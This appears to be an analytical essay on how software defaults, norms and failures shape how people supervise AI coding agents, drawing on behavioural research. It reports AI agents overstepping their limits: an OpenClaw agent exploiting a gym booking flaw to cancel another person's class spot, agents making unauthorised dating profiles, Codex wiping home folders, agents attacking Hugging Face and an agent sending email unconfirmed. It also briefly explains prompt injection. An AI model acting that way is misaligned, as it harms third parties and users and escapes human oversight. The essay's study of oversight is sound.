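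Better models may have driven both the demand and the products. O'Reilly compares the excitement about OpenClaw to April 2023, when an earlier autonomous agent called AutoGPT appeared, and asks why OpenClaw succeeded where so many similar projects hadn't. If people already wanted such an agent in 2023, a change in what they wanted can't fully explain OpenClaw's success in 2026. Perhaps agents had become good enough to be worth the risk. Users and companies could then have moved in the same direction at about the same time without influencing each other much.

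### What a default tells a new user

A default can change what people do without changing what they think. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. In yes-or-no choices, people ended up with the option about 27 percentage points more often when they had to opt out.

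Suppose that 30% of new users would turn on automated review without prompting. If it became the default and the default effect were of average size, 57% would use it. Usage would nearly double without any change in users' opinions.

The actual effect of a default could be much larger or smaller. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten weren't statistically significant and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services than on other decisions. They also worked better when two trained raters judged, from each study's design, that the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that the studies rarely varied this systematically.

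Changing modes in Claude Code takes one keyboard shortcut, so if most people keep automated review, the effort of switching is unlikely to be the main reason. They may like the mode, may not have noticed the alternatives, or may take the default as a recommendation.

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) found, in experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, that people read defaults as advice. When participants acted as policymakers, those willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants inferred from a donation default that the policymaker thought people ought to be donors.

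*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication with 602 Americans, confirmed this for both topics. It also added a version with no default, and found that people saw having no default as more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling. If the same is true of agents, Manual mode may not have seemed like a recommendation, since the agent just waits for permission. A new user who finds automated review already on is more likely to conclude that Anthropic recommends it.

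She may discount the recommendation because she knows Anthropic sells the agent. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Even if she trusts the company, she has learned only what it thinks, and a social norm depends on what she believes about people such as her colleagues.

An institution's decision can affect those beliefs too. Before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States in June 2015, Tankard and Paluck asked people to read an article that called a favourable ruling either likely or unlikely (*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, 2017). More than 1,600 people took part, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought other people were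 more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 other people in five rounds before and after the real decision. This time, people thought public support had risen, but their own opinions didn't reliably shift, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*. Everyone lived through the same ruling, so there was no comparison group, and news coverage and public reaction may have had as much influence as the decision itself.

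A software default is a much weaker signal than a Supreme Court ruling. Most people never hear about it, and a company that profits from the change has less authority to say where society is heading. But Tankard thinks opinions on marriage are hard to change because they are tied to other views, such as religious beliefs. Few people's opinions of permission prompts are tied to such beliefs, so a new default might change their own attitudes more easily than a ruling on marriage did.

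Anthropic's announcement also reported that users approve nearly all permission prompts, and that teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health already used automated review as their standard mode. Readers learn from this what others do, which could create an empirical expectation. People who just install the update don't get this information from the default.

How a change comes about may also matter. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a later study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage locally. According to Inverse, bias had been falling in the 15 states that hadn't, but rose after the federal ruling. The states differed in many other ways, so who made the decision may not explain the contrast. Still, programmers who chose automated review after a trial might approve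 of it more than those who got it through a company-wide decision, as Garner Health's 550 employees did.

### Influence in both directions

In its February study, Anthropic described the autonomy of agents as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by deciding whether to stop and ask. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and sought approval in 11%. Claude's autonomy would therefore rise if Anthropic trained it to ask less, even if users' settings and opinions stayed the same.

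The description is accurate, but it overstates how equal the three contributions are. Anthropic makes both the model and the product, while a user can only choose among the modes the company has built, or leave. It also describes how autonomously agents act, and we can't infer from that what users consider proper.

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six ways technology can change people's beliefs about what is good and right, and the behaviour that goes with them. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, make new relationships possible, alter what people in a relationship expect of one another, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they perceive a situation. Danaher and Sætra don't assume that technology is decisive, since ideologies and institutions matter too, and they don't claim that the new beliefs are better.

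One of their examples is the telephone. When phones had wires, a person who was out of the house couldn't answer and owed nobody an explanation. Once she carries a mobile phone, being unavailable is a choice she may have to defend. A similar change could happen in a programming team. When the only alternative to approval prompts was to switch off the checks, a programmer whose lunch break held up a job could say she had no other safe option. Once her company adopts automated review, her colleagues may ask why she still approves everything by hand.

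A new option can strengthen oversight in the same way. A programmer who bypassed all checks could once say that nothing else let her run a job overnight. Automated review also lets her do that, so she loses that excuse. If her colleagues begin to criticise her for still using the bypass, the norm has become stricter for people like her, even though it has become looser for those who used to approve each action.

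Companies can also influence how people think of agents. Trębacz and colleagues call Codex a "personal team of expert agents" that can't stop work every few minutes to wait for authorisation, and they hope that agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees. A user who thinks of her agent as an expert colleague may feel that checking every step is petty, though she probably wouldn't feel that way about a power tool.

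The words people use for supervision may matter just as much. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that a technology's moral effects depend on the concepts people apply to it. Its example is "brain death". Mechanical ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, and the new concept helped settle what that meant for doctors and organ donation.

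Oversight of agents could depend heavily on what people mean by "review". Suppose a team has a norm that someone must review every deletion. If its members come to count an automated check as review, they can stop reading the commands and still believe they follow the norm. A survey asking them whether deletions need review would show no change, even though no person reviews them any more.

These theories describe how norms could change, and historical cases suggest that several mechanisms can operate together. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* finds a variety of mechanisms in four episodes of radical moral change that involved technology. But a list of possible mechanisms isn't evidence that any of them has changed how people think agents should be supervised.

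### A small model of the loop

A simple model can show what would follow if defaults and norms did influence each other. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let autonomy run from 0, where a person approves every action, to 1, where nobody approves any. Let x be the level that users on average consider proper (the norm) and d the level that they get by default. In each period, the norm moves by

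a(d − x)

and the default moves by

b(x − d) + g

The coefficient a measures how strongly the default pulls the norm towards it, and b measures how strongly the norm pulls the default. The constant g is whatever pushes the default up regardless of what users consider proper, such as competition between companies. In this example, a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and g = 0.04, and the norm and the default both start at 0.2. The last column shows what happens to the default if it has no effect on the norm (a = 0).

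| Period | Norm | Default | Default if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.311 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.330 |
| 20 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.333 |

The default rises faster than the norm until the gap between them is about 0.1. After that, the norm rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a period. The default also rises by 0.01, which is the company's push of 0.04 minus 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1) for users' more cautious views.

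If a = 0, the norm stays at 0.2. The default still rises, but it levels off at about 0.33, where users' resistance cancels the push. For the first five periods, though, it rises almost as fast as it does when the norm is moving. So records of which mode people use could look much the same for a while whether or not anyone's idea of proper supervision had changed.

In the model, mutual influence also isn't enough to keep autonomy rising without a continuing push from something else. When g = 0, if the norm and the default both start at 0.2, neither changes. If the default starts at 0.6 instead, it falls and the norm rises until they meet at 0.3, where both stay.

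That push could come from users. Suppose that g = 0 but the norm gains an extra 0.04 a period, perhaps because people get used to good results. The norm and the default eventually both rise by 0.03 a period, with the norm 0.1 ahead. They rise together in the long run in both versions, so we have to look at the gap between them to see which is leading. The default gives more autonomy than users consider proper if companies lead, and less if users lead.

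Before August 2026, many Claude Code users had loosened the default settings, which suggests that at least those users were ahead of the product. However, x in the model represents what people think is proper, and some of these users may have bypassed the checks while believing they shouldn't. If many new users now switch from automated review back to Manual mode, that would suggest the default has moved ahead of them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how many have switched.

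The model simplifies a lot. It treats all users as one average person, and it has autonomy rising forever, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Automated review is also hard to place on the scale, because it removes most of the user's approvals but adds another kind of check.

### The weakest premise

Premise 5, that people who see the default as normal will want still more autonomy, is the weakest. It doesn't follow from the other four. In the version of the model where companies drive the change, users never ask for more autonomy than the default, because their idea of what is proper always lags behind the default.

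Tankard and Paluck's results also count against it. After the real ruling, people changed their minds about what others thought without reliably changing their own opinions. A programmer might similarly conclude that everyone else runs agents without approving each action, and do the same even though she doesn't want to give her agents more autonomy.

Successful automated review could weaken the demand. Users worked around the prompts because there were so many, and if an agent stops three times in 10,000 actions, they have little to work around. People might start asking for agents with wider access, for example to their bank accounts, but that would be a new demand. The old frustration with prompts isn't evidence for it, and neither is the higher rate of auto-approval among experienced users, which Anthropic measured before automated review became the default.

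Premise 4, that new users take the default as normal and proper, is more plausible. Other research shows that people read defaults as advice and that institutions can change beliefs about what others think, though none of it concerns agents. If the premise is false, *a* is close to zero, and the new defaults have changed what people do but not what they think they should do.

If premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false, the loop runs once and stops. New users would learn to see automated review as proper supervision, and most would be content with it. Any further loosening would need another cause, such as better models or the companies' own interest in agents that run for longer.

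## Do failures make people take control back?

A bad enough failure could lead people to restore the checks they have dropped. Psychological research supports two opposite predictions. In some experiments, people who see a system make mistakes abandon it too readily. In others, people who escape harm by luck conclude they were safe and take bigger risks next time.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

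*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates, and a model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made their own predictions and saw how they did, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

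The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same happened in the other three experiments that varied what people saw, even though people's errors were about twice as large as the model's in two of them. Seeing a person's mistakes did much less to discourage participants from using that person's forecasts.

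Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But participants in the first experiment had also overestimated the model, so some of their loss of confidence was a correction. The model earned an average of $1.78 over 10 forecasts, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the correct answer, so about 18% of its forecasts succeeded. The table compares the actual success rates with participants' estimates.

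| | Model's success rate | Own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Estimate after seeing neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Estimate after seeing only their own results | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| Estimate after seeing only the model's results | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Estimate after seeing both | 36.7% | 31.6% |

People who had seen only the model's results judged it most realistically, but they thought they could beat it because they hadn't learned how bad their own forecasts were. That doesn't explain why people who had seen both the model's results and their own usually chose not to bet on the model across the experiments, since on average they still rated it as slightly more accurate.

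A user who restores permission prompts after her agent's first serious mistake may likewise have expected too much of it, in which case she is learning from experience. But restoring the prompts is a mistake if she overrates her own checking. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked far more dangerous commands than testers did, so someone who goes back to manual approval because automated review missed one command may be switching to a worse reviewer.

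People don't always distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe mixed results from earlier research. For example, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but in some studies of logic problems, people agreed more with arguments that came from a computer.

The experiments with forecasts probably exaggerate how readily users would give up an agent. Participants in the first experiment had to make ten forecasts whichever option they chose, so rejecting the model didn't add any work. A programmer who takes control back from an agent has to answer its prompts or do the job herself. The model was also off by about 22 percentiles on average, so anyone who watched it saw many errors, whereas a good coding agent rarely makes an obvious one.

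### How much control is enough?

A small amount of control can prevent much of this reaction. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high-school students' results on a maths test. When they had to use a model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In another experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could change its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could change them by only 2, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change them at all.

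In a further experiment, 818 people used the model for a first round of forecasts, but only some of them could adjust its answers. After learning how far off the forecasts had been, people who couldn't adjust them became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, while those who could did not, although their forecasts were no more accurate. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to leave everything to the model, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

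So having some control made people more willing to give it up later. If the same is true of agents, permission prompts may help a new user become comfortable enough to turn them off. The prompts may also keep her using the agent after a failure, whether or not they make another failure less likely. The comparison isn't exact, because a user who always clicks "yes" has no effect on what the agent does, unlike someone who adjusts a forecast.

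Advice to companies is similar. The Indian Express describes a guide to adopting agents, co-written by the Wharton marketing professor Stefano Puntoni, which cites research that people prefer agents with moderate autonomy. Too little makes an agent seem less useful, and too much reduces people's sense of freedom and control. The guide suggests letting users edit, pause, stop or reverse an agent's actions. Those controls can be valuable, but the forecasting experiments suggest that much weaker ones might raise users' confidence nearly as much.

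### Failures that do no harm

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They judged the manager about as favourably after a near-miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

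In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data about failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near-misses. Across these follow-up studies, people who knew about near-misses chose riskier options because the situation felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that near-misses mainly change how dangerous the consequences seem. In the earlier model of permission prompts, this means that the perceived loss L falls and risk tolerance stays the same.

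Feeling safer after a near-miss can be a mistake because the event shows both that the agent made an error and that the error did no lasting harm. Suppose a user thinks her agent picks the wrong folder in one of every 1,000 deletions, and that half of those mistakes destroy something she can't recover. The risk of permanent loss is then one in 2,000 per deletion. During the next 100 deletions, the agent picks the wrong folder once, but she happens to have copied the files that morning.

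If her estimate of how often the wrong folder gets deleted has the weight of 1,000 earlier deletions, she should now expect two mistakes in 1,100 deletions. If her estimate of how often those mistakes do harm has the weight of two earlier mistakes, one of them harmful, she should now expect a third of mistakes to do harm. Her estimate of the risk of harm per deletion then rises to one in 1,650. But if she counts the incident as just another good result, her estimate falls to one in 2,200.

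Escaping harm doesn't always make people complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but became more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened. Dillon calls these resilient and vulnerable near-misses, respectively. She also cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. It found that evacuating for the first, which missed South Carolina, had little influence on people's decisions about the second.

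Users of agents are sometimes right to interpret a near miss as evidence of resilience. If a programmer's version-control system restores a deleted file, and would do so every time, she has learned that this type of mistake does her little harm. If the file survived only because she had emailed it to a colleague that morning, she was lucky, and the incident shows that her protection is inadequate. The two incidents look alike afterwards because she gets her file back in both.

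This distinction helps reconcile the two predictions. People in the forecasting experiments saw every error and knew that errors would cost them money, while people in the near-miss experiments saw an outcome that looked like a success. An agent that visibly ruins a day's work should therefore make users more cautious, but one that nearly ruins it may make them less cautious unless they think about what could have happened.

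### Does the Challenger analogy fit?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had seen damage to seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttles had come back safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what went wrong at NASA the normalisation of deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) summarises her idea that when organisations get away with relaxing their safety standards, the relaxed attitude starts to become part of their culture.

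The essay he is recommending, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies this idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although it isn't, especially when an attacker is involved. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Rehberger says companies increasingly let such systems take consequential actions and, because it mostly goes well, become less cautious or drop human oversight. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

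In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (January 2026), Willison picked OpenClaw and similar software as the most likely cause of a "Challenger disaster" because of the risk of prompt injection.

Rehberger's argument is about vendors and other organisations, and the analogy fits them better than it fits individual users. NASA had written safety rules, so an investigator could compare people's actions with the rules. Most individuals have never written down which of their agent's actions they will check. If a user drops a check after 719 deletions without a problem, she may be departing from a standard, or she may be applying the same standard to better evidence. It is hard to call her behaviour deviant without a rule that predates the good results.

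Some users have something like a rule, such as Anthropic's advice on when to bypass permission checks or Sam Altman's resolution not to give Codex full access. But Altman dropped his resolution almost at once, which looks more like giving in to temptation than like a standard slipping gradually.

An organisation can also pass a lowered standard on to new employees, who never knew the old one. This can't happen to a person working alone, but it could happen in a programming team, particularly if newcomers copy settings files from colleagues who have loosened them. The team could then stop following a rule without anyone deciding to abandon it.

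People study the Challenger case in depth because it ended in disaster, which also limits its value as evidence. Other organisations may have relaxed unnecessarily strict rules and never had an accident. To learn how dangerous it is to relax a rule after good results, we would need to count those cases too. Rehberger's essay describes a plausible danger, but it doesn't measure how many companies have lowered their standards or how much harm followed.

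### After an agent oversteps

In August 2026, an Australian man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class. He asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Claude, whether it could move him to the top. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), the agent found that the gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the spot of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The Indian Express reports that the agent had also booked classes weeks before reservations opened.

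Andrew said he didn't beat himself up about the incident, but called it "a warning signal to use it responsibly". He seems to have seen it as what Dillon calls a vulnerable near-miss. But in that comment he described an attitude rather than a change in how he supervises the agent, and he seems to have meant to keep using it.

He also had little selfish reason to change anything. The loss fell on another gym-goer, and he gained a place in the queue. If he counts only his own losses, L is close to zero, and a check isn't worth making however often the agent does this. Under the earlier model, a check is worthwhile only if he also cares what happens to the other person or what people will think of him. Bicchieri expects social norms to develop in this kind of conflict, but that could happen here only if the person who lost her place found out why.

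An earlier case also harmed someone other than the user. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says OpenClaw set up dating profiles for users, sometimes without their knowledge. At least one fake profile used a real person's photos without permission.

A failure can also lead people to demand better security in the systems that agents act on. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, responded to the gym incident by arguing that AI systems will exploit any vulnerability, so defences have to improve very fast. That is sensible advice for whoever runs the gym's software, but a user who blames only the software has no reason to watch his agent more closely.

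The July 2026 incidents in which Codex wiped some users' home folders are different because the users themselves bore the loss. A user who then turned on automated review would have added checks without taking back any decisions, while one who restored manual approval prompts would have taken back control, at least formally.

Even that change might be temporary for good reasons. In the earlier example, a sensible user stopped checking deletions of project folders after 719 clean ones. If the 720th destroys the wrong folder, her best estimate of the failure rate jumps to 2 in 722, or one in 361, and checks are worthwhile again. After another 719 clean deletions, the estimate falls below one in 720 and she should stop again. Researchers surveying her soon after the failure would find her checking every deletion, and later they would find her checking none, although her risk tolerance had never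 changed. They would need to see her stop much sooner to show that she had forgotten the failure.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face change users' behaviour?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a much more serious failure, but it didn't happen because a user had chosen a permissive setting. OpenAI's later pauses in its own work aren't evidence about users either, because the company was making decisions about its own systems, and users could have left their settings unchanged during the pauses.

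To show that users reacted to the attack, a study would have to compare their settings, usage or opinions before and after it. Anthropic's detailed figures on Claude Code settings are from June, so they provide only a baseline. A simple comparison with autumn figures would mislead, because Anthropic made automated review the default in August, and either that change or the attack could make sessions with the checks bypassed rarer. A better test would follow people who had pinned their own settings before July, since the new default didn't change those settings.

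Biometric Update's report on Ping Identity's 2026 consumer survey doesn't show that trust in AI agents fell, although its headline said that trust in autonomous agents had sunk after security incidents. The only decline it reports is in the share of consumers who fully trust organisations to manage their identity data, which fell from 17% in 2025 to 12%. Someone who lost faith in her bank after a data breach would contribute to that decline even if she had never heard of an AI agent.

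Trust in agents may well have fallen, but the article doesn't show this because it gives figures for agents only from 2026, with nothing to compare them to. It also reports no question that links people's answers to any incident.

### Do people regret errors or overreach?

Andrew's agent did its job too well, if anything, which raises the question of whether users object to an agent's mistakes or to actions they never meant to permit. Pochampally, An and Chen studied this in *Assistant or Actor* (2026) with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account, and rated every task on five-point scales.

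| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest thing about the email was that the agent sent it without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work competently. The schedule produced a milder version of this regret. It was useful, but eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them.

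High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. The researchers considered the assignment check the most consequential task, but students were as relaxed about it as about the low-stakes ones. In that task the agent only told students which file to submit, so they could check before acting, whereas the email went to another person and they couldn't take it back. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

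The study also doesn't fully separate overreach from error. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have wanted a preview because they had found something to correct. The task was also to draft and send the email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. The agent had followed the instruction, and the student realized afterwards that they wanted a final say. The researchers also asked about the most confusing or risky part of each task, so the students' answers don't necessarily express regret.

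The ratings suggest that an unwelcome action may not make people want more control in general. If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust rose from 3.10 for the email back up to 3.95 for the next task, and their wish for the agent to ask first fell from 4.65 to 2.50. They seem to have decided that the agent shouldn't send emails unreviewed but didn't need closer supervision in everything. At the end, 18 of the 20 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones.

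We can't tell how much the experience changed the students, because 15 were already worried about security and unintended actions before they started, and the researchers didn't ask the approval questions beforehand. The students were also new to agents like this one, and nothing they did had real consequences, so we can learn little from the study about someone who has relied on an agent for a year.

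Users may also ask for previews and then not read them carefully. In Yan's experiment, even people who had to approve every action let through many that went beyond the assigned tasks. The forecasting experiments suggest that the confirmation step the students wanted would make them happier with the agent and more forgiving of its mistakes, even if they approved nearly every email without reading it.

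## What evidence would show that norms have changed?

The share of sessions that run without permission prompts can rise because agents improve, users become habituated, norms change, the default changes or the mix of users changes. These explanations lead to different predictions about other things, which researchers could check. Each row of the table assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | The same user over time | New users | A switch to an unfamiliar agent | The default returns to manual approval | Judgements of other people's carelessness |
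|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got safer | Checks less as failures get rarer | Check less than earlier newcomers, once they learn the agent's record | Checks more until the new agent proves itself | Turns the prompts off again | No change, if the failure rate is the same |
| Habituation | Pays less attention as prompts pile up | Start out as attentive as earlier newcomers | Pays attention again if the prompts look different | Reads prompts carefully at first, then less so | No change |
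| The norm changed | Checks less even if the agent stays the same | Check less from the first day | Checks less there too | Turns the prompts off again | Milder |
| The default changed | Changes when the default does | Keep the default they start with | Keeps the new agent's default | Goes back to approving actions | No change |
| The mix of users changed | No change | Differ from earlier newcomers | Supervises as she always has | Picks the mode she always preferred | No change in any one person, though the average may move |

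Bringing back Manual mode can't establish whether a user's agent has become safer or the norm has changed, because she would turn the prompts off again in either case. Giving her an unfamiliar agent could separate the two explanations, but only roughly. Biswas and colleagues found that confidence in an AI carries over from one task to the next, so she might check the new agent less just because the old one was good.

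How people judge others is the most useful evidence, provided that the question states how often the agent fails. Even then, people might judge others more mildly because they privately tolerate more risk than before, rather than because of what they believe about their peers. Researchers have to ask about those beliefs directly to tell the two explanations apart.

### Measuring a norm rather than a habit

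Logs record people's behavior, and ordinary surveys record their stated opinions. Krupka and Weber (2013) measured norms in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* by paying people to guess what others would say.

The researchers described situations to 199 people at American universities and listed the actions open to the person in each one. In their practice example, someone who finds a wallet in a coffee shop can take it, ask around, leave it alone or hand it to the manager. Participants rated each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The researchers then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in their session. A participant who saw nothing wrong with keeping a wallet could therefore expect to earn more by giving the answer she expected others to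 give. The researchers left out a neutral option because participants might have chosen it just to match one another.

The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and their average is the action's norm score. The method can distinguish between actions with the same outcome. In one situation, a person with $10 gave $2 to someone who had nothing. In another, both people started with $5 and one took $3 from the other. Both situations end with one person holding $8 and the other $2, but giving $2 scored −0.44 and taking $3 scored −0.67. This is useful for studying oversight because an email that somebody checked can be identical to one that nobody checked.

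An item about agents might read:

Your colleague Maya answers customers' emails with an AI agent that can write and send replies. In tests, one reply in 200 contained a mistake, which a second email could correct. This afternoon the agent has 20 replies to send, and Maya has time to read them.

Respondents would rate four things that Maya could do:

- read every reply before it goes out
- read only the replies that an automated check flags
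- let the agent send everything, then read the replies afterwards
- let the agent send everything and read nothing.

They would earn a small bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common answer in their own occupation.

This covers only what people think others approve of. To test the rest of Bicchieri's definition, the survey should add separate questions:

1. What would you do in Maya's place?
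2. Do you think Maya should read the replies before they go out?
3. Of 100 people in your occupation who use such an agent, how many send replies unread? (empirical expectation)
4. How many of those 100 would say that Maya should read them first? (normative expectation)
5. What would you do if you learned that 80 of the 100 send replies unread? What if only 20 did?

Suppose the share of people who would send replies unread rises from 30% to 50% over two years, while the share who say Maya should read them stays at 70%. If people correctly guess that about 70% say this, a habit has spread but the normative expectation hasn't changed. If they now guess only 40%, the expectation has weakened even though people's own opinions haven't changed. The fifth question tests whether these opinions and expectations affect what people do.

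A norm can also stay the same while people come to care less about it. Krupka and Weber write the value of an action as

V + γN

where V is what the person gains from it, N is its norm score and γ is how much she cares about doing what others consider appropriate. Suppose that skipping the 20 emails saves Maya ten minutes, that reading them scores 0.9 and sending them unread scores −0.5, and that γ is worth ten minutes per point. Skipping costs her 1.4 × 10 = 14 minutes' worth of disapproval, so she reads them. If the score for sending them unread rises to 0, the cost falls to nine minutes and she stops reading. But she would also stop if the scores stayed the same and γ fell to seven, since 1.4 × 7 is 9.8. In the experiments that Krupka and Weber analysed, people's concern for norms was fairly stable, at roughly $5 for an appropriate action over an inappropriate one. It may be less stable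 for a practice as new as supervising agents.

The method could also measure official rules instead of norms. If every employer tells its staff to read what an agent writes, "very inappropriate" is the obvious rating for not reading it when respondents are trying to match each other's answers, even if nobody in their office would mind.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, applied the method to AI acting for people. In their British experiment, with 1,153 participants, either a person or a language model acting for her divided £10 with a stranger. An equal split got the best rating in both cases, but participants rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when the model made them. A survey that recorded only the most approved action would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to ask about every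 level of checking in Maya's case. The experiment measured norms about sharing money, and only in autumn 2025, so it doesn't show what people expect of supervision or whether norms have changed.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) comes closer to Bicchieri's separate questions. Participants in a cooperation game said what they expected others to contribute and how socially acceptable each contribution would be. Their answers were much the same in groups with human partners as in groups with AI partners.

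Whom researchers ask about norms may not matter much. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found in *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders* that people who gave money, received it or only watched reported the same norms. This needs checking for agents, because Maya's customers have less reason than her colleagues to excuse her.

### Test 1: users who got the new default earlier and later

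Claude Code users on the Pro, Max and Team plans got the new default on 14 August 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic planned to give it to its other customers. Until then, researchers could have compared users who had the default with users who didn't.

Showing that norms have changed would require an outcome that the default doesn't set by itself, such as the share of users who review the agent's changes before sharing them with colleagues, which users can do in any mode. The figures in this table are invented.

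| | Early August | Mid-September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default changed on 14 August | 60% | 51% | −9 points |
| Default not yet changed | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

The 4-point fall in the second group is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it from the fall in the first group gives the effect of the new default:

(51 − 60) − (66 − 70) = −5 points

This is called a difference-in-differences estimate. The groups can start from different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the new default. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months.

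Users who had pinned a mode kept it. If they made up 40% of the first group, and their reviewing changed only as much as the second group's did, the other 60% account for the whole 5 points, and the effect on them was about 8 points. To exclude pinned users, researchers would have to drop them from both groups, because people who pin their settings probably differ from people who don't. Some companies had also turned on automated review for their staff before August. If those companies were in the second group, the estimate would be too small.

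New models can distort a comparison between groups if they reach one group sooner or change its work more. They come out so often that a study can hardly avoid them. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes data from 500 companies that use the coding tool Cursor, collected from July 2025 to March 2026. Two major models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out during that period.

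News of incidents might also affect the groups differently. After an attack by AI agents, a company's security team can tighten the rules for all its staff the next day, while an individual subscriber may not hear about it. Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, could reach both groups at once. If it changed everyone's idea of proper supervision equally, the calculation would subtract that change and show no effect.

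Price could also explain some of the difference between the groups. On 7 August, a week before the default changed for Pro, Max and Team users, Anthropic stopped charging them for the extra processing that automated review needs. The other customers still had to pay.

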